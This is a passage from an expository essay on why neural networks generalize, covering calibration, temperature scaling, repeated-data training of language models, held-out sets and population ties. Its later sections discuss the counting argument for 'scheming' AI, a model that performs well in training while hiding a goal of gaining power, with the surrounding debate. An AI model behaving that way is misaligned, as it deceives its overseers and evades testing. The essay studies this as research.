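Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, came close to testing the joining premise directly. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into bins, and split it as follows:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

The first term on the right concerns optimization and the second generalization, just as R is R̂ plus the generalization gap.

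The data came from CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million synthetic images that a generative model produced in imitation of CIFAR-10. The main task was to tell cars from trucks. One vision transformer trained for 100 epochs (passes) on the same 10,000 images. A comparison run used fresh images at every epoch, a million in all. The two runs had the same amount of training and differed only in whether images were reused.

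With repeated images, training and test ECE were both below 0.05 for most of the first 1,000 batches, even while test error was above 20%. By batch 992, the network was making most of its predictions with at least 90% confidence, and test ECE had started to rise although test error was still falling. By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were near zero, and test ECE was close to test error. With fresh images, ECE stayed low on both training and test data.

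At the endpoint, where the network is certain of every answer, its ECE equals its error rate, which is zero on training images it has fitted and equals the test error on new ones. In both runs the network was calibrated on its training data, so the R̂ version of premise 2 held about equally well for the perturbations that matter here. Only the network trained on fresh data was also calibrated on new data.

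Carrell and colleagues also report an empirical bound:

|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|.

The bound held throughout training for convolutional networks, transformers and other architectures, and the same trends appeared on all ten classes with 25,000 images. The researchers say it is not universal, and an invented case shows why. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half its answers and 50% on the other half. In training it is right at exactly those rates, but on new data it is right 70% of the time on both halves. Overall accuracy is 70% in both training and testing, so the error gap is zero, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. The bound is a regularity in how these networks overfit, so matching training and test accuracy is, on its own, some evidence that a network is calibrated, but not proof.

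In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked expected calibration error (ECE) and sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves around the current parameters, in small networks during training on CIFAR-10. On the training data, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 across five optimization methods. On test data, it was 0.96 or higher for three of the methods, but only 0.15 for AdamW, a standard choice, and slightly negative for Muon, a newer method. Muon brought training ECE to almost zero while test ECE stayed high.

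Their explanation uses an example's margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They prove that ECE is at most the number of rival classes times the average of e^(−margin), where each margin is the smallest among slightly altered versions of the input. The theorem holds for any distribution, including the training sample. Once a network correctly classifies every training example and its altered versions, scaling up the network's scores drives the bound on training ECE towards zero. A misclassified test example has a negative margin, so the same scaling makes its term in the test bound grow exponentially. Because this is only an upper bound, the evidence that test ECE actually rises comes from the measurements.

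The two studies disagree on one detail. Carrell and colleagues found that training ECE stayed close to zero throughout training, whereas Morosini and colleagues saw it climb and then fall. Networks may therefore be less reliably calibrated on their training sets than the 2022 results suggested, at least before they have fitted the data.

### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a score for each class and gives the class a probability proportional to e^score. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one positive number T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, a T below 1 makes them less even, and neither changes which class is most probable. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed choosing the T with the lowest log loss on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training.

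Scaling by one number, fitted on 5,000 images, removed most of the miscalibration of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Its test ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%.

This is a hard case for the argument that training makes every easy improvement. The correction lowered population risk, but training had not made it. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by T has exactly the same effect as the correction, so the corrected network belongs to the same class as the original, and SGD could have reached it.

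Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain why in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. They prove that if a classifier gets every example in a dataset right, its log loss on that dataset strictly falls as T falls to zero. If it gets at least one wrong, a single best temperature exists. The first case applies to a network on the training set it has fitted, and the second applies to the same network on new data. Guo and colleagues describe the same mechanism in training, where a network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly reduces the loss further by becoming more confident.

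For example, suppose a two-class network always assigns 99% probability to the class it predicts, and its predictions are right on all of its training examples and 90% of new ones.

| Temperature | Confidence | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.919 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.470 |
| 2.09 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 76% | 0.275 | 0.390 |

Raising T from 1 to 2.09 increases training loss by 0.095 nats and lowers population loss by 0.144 nats. Further training moves the network up the table.

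Overfitting may be only part of the explanation for poor calibration. Mattei and Loureiro point to results on logistic regression with many inputs, where calibration gets better and then worse again as the number of parameters grows. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim to have identified causes, but they found that stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) kept improving calibration well after it had stopped improving accuracy, as one would expect if unchecked growth in the scores were the cause.

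Whether population risk rises or falls during training can also depend on the loss. In one run by Guo and colleagues, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test log loss rose, so the same network's population risk went down under zero-one loss and up under log loss.

A correction can overfit the validation set. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, multiplies the 100 scores by a 100 × 100 matrix and adds a constant to each, which takes 10,100 parameters. Fitted on the same 5,000 images, it left the 110-layer network with an ECE of 25.49%, worse than no correction. Even a correction with one parameter can overfit if the set is small. A classifier that is right 99% of the time gets 50 examples in a row right with probability 0.61, and the fitted temperature is then zero. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the fit slightly.

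### Language models trained on the same text many times

Developers of language models have relied on having more text than they could use, but the supply of good text is now growing more slowly than computing power. Several groups have therefore measured the effects of training on repeated text.

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 epochs on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the usual amount for that size. Validation loss was lowest at epoch 16, at 4.015 nats per token, and rose from then on. At epoch 100, the model would fit its training text better than at epoch 16 but fit new text worse.

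Fifteen further passes were still worth making after the first, so R does not necessarily start to rise as soon as the gradient stops being unbiased. While the model is far from fitting either the sample or the population, the two gradients are mostly similar. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) calls this the "effectively online" regime, in which losses follow the formulas for one-pass training. In its language-model experiments on 10 to 100 million tokens, validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached the minimum earlier.

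Their mathematical theory covers a simpler model, which is linear in randomly chosen features and trains on the same batches in the same order every epoch. If E such models, each with its own random features, train on the same data, averaging their predictions gives an expected error of

shared error + (individual error − shared error) / E.

When each model has as many parameters as examples and the labels contain no noise, the shared error stays bounded and the individual error eventually grows like the square root of training time. Averaging removes most of that growth and makes longer training worthwhile. The experiments agree in direction, with four averaged language models beating a single model of twice the width by 0.16 nats per token for the same computation. So the late rise in R depends on both the sample and quirks of the individual model that another model trained on the same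 text does not share.

How many times data can be repeated without harm depends on the setting. In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained 470-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens in total, repeating smaller datasets up to 128 times to reach that total. With ordinary next-token training, up to about 16 repetitions did no harm, but the models overfitted from about 32.

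Masked diffusion models can be trained on the same data more times than next-token models before performance suffers. A random selection of tokens is hidden on each pass and the model is trained to predict them, so the same passage poses a different problem each time. In Samuel and Charpentier's experiments, 128 repetitions did not harm this kind of training, although the model learned slowly, and a mixture of masked and next-token training did best. Chen and colleagues got part of the benefit for a next-token model by replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones, which moved the lowest validation loss to epoch 28 and reduced it to 3.841. Varying the inputs makes a passage harder to memorize, but it does not make the passage a fresh draw from D, since the text to be predicted is the same.

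Diffusion language models do eventually overfit. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw validation loss start to rise in runs of up to 1,000 epochs, sooner for larger models and later with more text. In a companion paper, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), they fitted a formula to more than 20,000 runs. In that formula, the number of epochs before overfitting begins is proportional to U^0.39/N^0.55, where U is the number of distinct tokens and N is the number of parameters. Doubling the amount of distinct text raises the number of epochs by about 31%, and doubling the model size lowers it by about 32%. For 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1,100 epochs, but that is a long extrapolation, and they warn that the fit tends to overstate the number.

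A model can keep improving at some tasks while its validation loss rises. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni and colleagues trained a next-token model with a billion parameters for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Once the model began to overfit, its loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions rose, but its loss on the wrong answers rose faster, so it kept getting better at telling them apart. They suggest that the model had become overconfident on some stretches of text. The result is reassuring about accuracy but worrying about calibration, because the theorems linking calibration to loss concern cross-entropy, which was rising.

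The number of passes therefore matters to the argument about pretraining. A model's training history bears on R if the model was trained on most documents once, in small steps, but mostly on R̂ if it was trained on them fifty times.

### Held-out data

Once the fresh data has been used up for training, we can no longer estimate R from the training loss, but we can estimate it from examples set aside beforehand. Because the model does not depend on those examples, measuring its error is just a matter of estimating a mean, as Dive into Deep Learning's *3.6. Generalization* explains. Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed model then applies, with its margin of 0.014 for 10,000 examples, even to a network that could memorize random labels.

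Held-out data can also replace premise 2. One can apply the perturbations to the finished model and measure the resulting error rates, instead of arguing that training must have removed every improvement in a family. For a thousand perturbations chosen without looking at the held-out set, 10,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate all the error rates simultaneously to within 0.023. The earlier union bound also had to cover a million possible models, because training had used the same examples.

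The held-out set must actually be independent of training. If the training text contains copies of held-out documents, the held-out loss is partly a training loss. A held-out set can also be used to estimate risk only for the distribution it was drawn from.

### Reusing a held-out set

Choosing among models by their held-out loss, as early stopping does, is a form of training, so the chosen model's held-out loss is on average slightly lower than its population risk. With a few dozen models and a large validation set, this bias is negligible. It becomes serious when each new model depends on how earlier ones scored.

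If we score the thousand coin-tossing classifiers from earlier on 10,000 held-out examples, the best will be right on about 51.6% of them. Suppose we instead learn only whether each classifier scores above 50%, reverse the predictions of those that don't, and take a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote will be right on about 60% of the held-out examples but still only 50% of new ones. We will have fitted a classifier to the held-out set using only 1,000 yes-or-no answers, without looking at any of the examples.

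If a thousand candidates are fixed in advance, the union bound has to cover a thousand models. If each candidate may depend on all the previous answers, it has to cover up to 2^1000 models, and the width for 10,000 examples grows from 0.023 to 0.19.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes letting the analyst use the training set freely but consult the held-out set only through an algorithm that limits how much it reveals. One of its guarantees holds because the record of answers then has a short description. If the algorithm confirms what the training set suggested in all but at most ten cases out of a thousand, far fewer records are possible, and the width falls to about 0.06. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the protection eventually runs out, because the number of bad hypotheses this reusable holdout can handle grows only as the square of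 the size of the set.

Ordinary research extracts information much less efficiently than the voting scheme does. This fits the earlier finding that a decade of tuning on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy on new test sets. But this evidence concerns the accuracy of whole models. Someone who tries successive corrections on the same validation set, keeping whatever lowers the loss, still needs another set that was not used in the search.

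## When the risks do not single out one model

A fresh held-out set can separate two models that fit the training sample equally well if their population risks differ. But models with practically the same population risk can still behave differently, and more data from D will not separate them.

### Ties on the sample and ties in the population

In a sample tie, models have the same training risk but different population risks. Suppose two classifiers make no errors on the training set, but one is wrong on 47% of new inputs. The chance that that classifier gets all 100 of 100 fresh examples right is 0.53¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10²⁸. The training set does not separate the two because the procedure used it to choose from an enormous class. Concentration of the measured risk around the population risk helps here, either on fresh data or through a tight enough bound over the class.

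In a population tie, two models have the same or nearly the same population risk but differ on a set B of inputs with negligible probability π. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the two risks differ by at most π. If π is one in a billion, a sample of 100 million examples has about a 90% chance of containing nothing from B. Concentration inequalities show that R̂ is close to R, but this doesn't help when R itself is tied, because even knowing R exactly would not distinguish the models.

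Behaviour on B hardly matters if the model only receives inputs from D, unless one bad response to an input in B does more harm than the loss function measures. It also matters if later inputs come from another distribution in which B is common.

### The bad-minima experiment

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, looked for bad sample ties on purpose. In their main example, a network learns to separate two classes of points that wind around each other in a spiral. They added to the usual cross-entropy a second term, computed on extra examples from the same distribution:

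(1 − β) × average of −ln p over the training set + β × average of −ln(1 − p) over the extra examples,

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The second term is lowest when the network gets the extra examples wrong. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero.

They ran ordinary SGD, saved the parameters after every tenth epoch, and used the altered loss to search from each saved point. Near each point, the search found networks with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD ended with perfect training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, both kinds of training reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1% with the ordinary loss and 28.2% with the altered one.

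As in the random-label experiments, training risk does not separate the good networks from the bad ones, but here both kinds fit the same true labels. We therefore cannot tell from training risk alone which of them training will return. The experiment is not evidence that ordinary training will return a bad one, because finding the bad networks required extra examples and a loss that rewarded misclassifying them.

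Huang and colleagues explain SGD's success by the volume of the basins around good and bad solutions. Around each solution they measured how far the parameters could move in 3,000 random directions before the training loss passed 0.1, and used these distances to estimate the basin's volume. For the house numbers, the basins around good solutions were at least 10^10,000 times larger than those around bad ones, so a search that landed at random would practically never land in a bad basin. Ratios this large come from the number of dimensions. With 270,000 parameters, a basin 10% wider in every direction has about 10^11,000 times the volume.

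The starting point also helps determine which of the tied models training returns. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes starting points, constructed using only unlabelled training inputs, from which ordinary SGD converges to solutions that generalize badly.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, extended the volume measurements to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Adding wrongly labelled examples, even as few as 3% of the training set, usually led to solutions with noticeably smaller basins, which supports the volume explanation. But they also compared a network trained on 60 digits with networks trained on up to 60,000, all of which fit the 60. The network trained on all 60,000 classified 97.7% of test images correctly, compared with 67.5% for the one trained on 60, yet the more accurate network had the smaller basin. Volume can therefore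 explain both why training avoids the worst of the tied models and why it doesn't find the best one.

### Language models with equal test loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that large language models are closer to a saturation regime, where many models reach the lowest test loss as well as the lowest training loss. Much of deep learning theory studies what they call the interpolation regime, where many models reach the lowest training loss and the question is which of them do well on test data.

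Their simplest example is a language in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. Two rules define it: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero. A model can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's.

Suppose one model matches the language exactly on all grammatical strings and continues "abaa" with "bb", while another is identical except that it continues "abaa" with "aa". They give different probabilities only to strings that begin with "abaa". Those strings never occur, so the two models have the same population cross-entropy and the same training loss on any sample that could occur.

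Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it ungrammatical prompts of eight letters. Its completions followed the first rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, whereas before training they never did. They then trained two more transformers, one with an extra loss term that encouraged following the rule on such prompts and one with a term that discouraged it. All three reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates. The 43.7% must therefore come from the procedure's inductive bias, which is whatever besides the data makes it return one solution instead of another.

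In real text few prompts have a probability of exactly zero, so Reizinger and colleagues also define an approximate version. A property of a distribution p is ε-non-identifiable if some other distribution q lacks the property although its Kullback–Leibler divergence from p is at most ε. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. They start from a theoretical model of text that has this ability and, after certain long prompts, swap the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers. If those are 90% and 10%, the swap adds 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats, to the divergence for each such prompt. If one text in a billion contains such a prompt, the average divergence is less than two billionths of a nat per text. Longer prompts are rarer, so limiting the swap to them can make the divergence as small as one likes, while the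 altered model still answers all of the affected prompts wrongly.

Someone who knows where two such models differ can tell them apart by typing "abaa" and reading the reply. This amounts to sampling from a different distribution that gives B positive probability, and it requires a good idea of what B contains.

### The counting argument for scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers a hypothetical case in which the inputs that distinguish two models would be hard to sample. He uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for some other goal later. If a schemer behaves well on everything that resembles training, it can match a well-intentioned model on both training risk and population risk. The two would differ only on inputs that convince the schemer it has a real opportunity to gain power, and a tester would have to imitate those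 inputs convincingly.

Carlsmith assumes that the models in question have goals and understand that they are in training, and that performing well really would serve a schemer's long-term goal. The counting argument then runs:

1. To earn high reward, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal.
3. So there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward.
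4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

If training rewards collecting gold coins, a non-schemer has to value gold coins, the reward itself, or something closely correlated with them. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and collect coins as a means to that goal.

Carlsmith puts little weight on this strict version, because its last step treats all the tied models as equally likely. He compares this to guessing that Bob had Chinese food for dinner because his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, which is a poor guess if Bob may prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version: training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it. He calls this version unprincipled and informal.

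He also shows that a large count may matter little. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps would cancel the advantage, and a large training run may take more than a million steps. This works only if something distinguishes the two kinds of model during training. If scheming loses some reward, for example because the extra reasoning takes up capacity, then gradient descent can act on that difference, but the two kinds of model were never exactly tied.

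### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that only has to fit the sample can do anything elsewhere. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right, and the share of those that also get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet the network learned to add. Belrose and Pope use the bad-minima experiment to answer the reply that networks cannot represent the overfitting functions.

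They argue that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes, and dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give everything a probability of 50%. They also doubt that goals are the right thing to count, because they see a goal as a way of describing a pattern of behaviour. On their view, a network need not contain a separate component where training could insert a goal such as making paperclips or staples. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

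The parody refutes the inference from "more functions of this kind exist" to "training will probably return one". It is weaker evidence that training avoids schemers, because overfit models tie with models that generalize only on the sample, while schemers would tie with non-schemers on the population too. Good results on held-out data show that, among models that fit the sample, SGD tends to return ones with low R. A schemer that behaves well throughout D also has low R, so those results are not evidence against it.

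Carlsmith made a similar point in his reply to Belrose and Pope. Knowing that Bob went golfing, in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, tells us little about where he eats. To extend the argument from overfitting to scheming, one would have to name a property that SGD favours and show that schemers lack it. Belrose and Pope briefly suggest some candidates, including a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer, by contrast, has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues. This kind of claim could break a tie in population risk, but it would still need evidence that the bias is strong enough in large models and that it governs behaviour on inputs that almost never occur in training.

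### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope's parody wrongly counts behaviours instead of the programs, or network parameter settings, that produce them. If a program is chosen by tossing a fair coin for each bit of an endless string, a program that needs 20 bits has probability 2⁻²⁰, because the remaining bits can be anything.

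Suppose a 20-bit program captures the pattern in the data, while memorizing the data takes 40 bits, plus 10 more to specify what happens on unseen inputs. There are 1,024 memorizing programs, each with a share of 2⁻⁵⁰, so together they have 2⁻⁴⁰. The single program that generalizes has 2⁻²⁰, about a million times as much. If programs are weighted this way, the argument implies that networks will generalize.

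Hubinger then applies the same count to scheming. He splits a model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective, and assumes that the first two are equally long in both cases. Let the simplest aligned objective take 15 bits. Let 10 bits be enough to make an objective long-term, with 20 more to say which long-term objective it is. Any particular schemer's objective then takes 30 bits, twice as many as the aligned one. But nearly any choice of the last 20 bits gives a schemer, so schemers as a group have a share of 2⁻¹⁰ against 2⁻¹⁵ and win by 32 to 1. (The numbers are invented; the argument requires only that 10 is less than 15.)

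The result depends on which other objectives one counts. If 64 other objectives of 15 bits each also led to high reward without any long-term aim, the non-schemers would have a share of slightly more than 2⁻⁹ and outweigh the schemers by about 2 to 1. Belrose objected that giving short programs exponentially more weight is a substantive assumption rather than indifference, and that neural networks need not resemble random programs. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from fair coin tosses. He accepts that real networks have other biases, but considers the weighting a reasonable first approximation.

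How much a few bits matter depends on why training favors simplicity. Carlsmith distinguishes between simplicity that helps a model earn reward, by freeing parameters for other uses, and simplicity as an extra criterion that applies even when rewards are equal. He estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a very large model's capacity. Freeing so little would hardly change the reward. If simplicity is an extra criterion, even ten bits would favor the simpler model by a factor of a thousand under Hubinger's count. Carlsmith adds that all these models need such concepts anyway to understand the world, so a simpler goal can save only some of the bits used to point to a concept. Picking one concept out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits.

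An experiment can study inductive bias directly by making the risks exactly equal. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that when two policies earned identical reward, traits present before reinforcement learning largely determined which policy training produced. A control model without those traits mostly behaved differently.

The premises in this dispute concern three different things:

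| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Schemers and non-schemers can earn equally high reward (Carlsmith) | Training risk |
| Scheming may cost some reward (Carlsmith) | Training risk; if true, it breaks the tie |
| A schemer would do as well on fresh examples of the same kind (implicit in the counting argument) | Population risk |
| Networks that fit their sample usually do well on new data (Belrose and Pope) | Population risk of the models that training returns |
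| The more numerous kind of model is more likely (strict counting argument) | Bias among ties |
| Networks favour functions that change little with their inputs (Belrose and Pope) | Bias among ties |
| Models with a shorter common core are more likely (Hubinger) | Bias among ties |

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces loose talk of counting with a formula. It describes a Bayesian learner, who starts with a prior probability for every parameter setting and multiplies it by e raised to the power of −n times the training loss. The resulting weight of a region of parameter space is e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. For a region around one solution and a large sample,

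F ≈ n·loss + λ·log n.

Regions with lower free energy have more weight. The learning coefficient λ describes the population loss near the solution. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose population loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε falls. With n examples, the learner barely distinguishes settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, so the relevant volume is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is about λ·log n.

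For a bowl-shaped loss in d dimensions, λ is d/2. It is lower when parameters can change without affecting the loss, as they often can in neural networks. A discussion beneath the post *My impression of singular learning theory* uses the loss θ₁²θ₂², which is zero along two crossing lines. In the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, this loss is below 0.0001 on about 5.6% of the area, compared with about 0.008% for the bowl θ₁² + θ₂². Its λ is ½, while the bowl's is 1. The theory is named after singularities, such as the point where the lines cross.

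If two solutions have the same loss, the ratio of their weights is about n raised to the difference in λ. With λ at 10 and 12 and a million examples, the learner favours the first solution by 10¹² to 1. A better fit can overcome this preference for lower λ if there are enough examples. Suppose one solution has a loss lower by 0.0001 nats but a λ higher by 50. At a million examples, its better fit lowers F by 100 and its higher λ raises F by 691, so the learner favours the solution with lower λ. At ten million, the better fit lowers F by 1,000 and the higher λ raises it by 806, so the learner favours the solution with lower loss.

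The formula can thus break a population tie, because models with equal R can have different λ. But λ depends only on R, which ignores behaviour on B, so the learner ends up with whatever behaviour on B accompanies the lowest λ, desirable or not. Applying this to schemers would require estimating λ for a schemer and for a comparable non-schemer.

A more basic objection is that the formula describes a Bayesian posterior, while gradient descent follows a single path from a starting point. One commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory* could see why SGD would end up in broad basins, but saw no mechanism that would draw it to singular points in particular. The post itself expresses doubt that the theory adds useful predictions to the simpler idea that training favours functions which many parameter settings produce. In the example with the crossing lines, every point on either line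 gives the same function, so knowing that training ends near the crossing would not change any prediction about behaviour.

The starting points described in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* are a concrete example of the objection, because the formula has no term for where training began. Fan and colleagues found another difficult case when they trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97 for 5,000 epochs instead of 500. Training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the volume of the basin shrank steadily. If SGD behaved like a settled Bayesian learner, we would expect it to move towards larger volumes when the loss stays the same. This case is not decisive, because basin volume at a fixed cutoff is only loosely related to λ, and the networks may have been far from settled after 500 epochs. In the image experiments, training found the larger basin at every dataset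 size, so volume is a better predictor of what SGD returns on some problems than on others.
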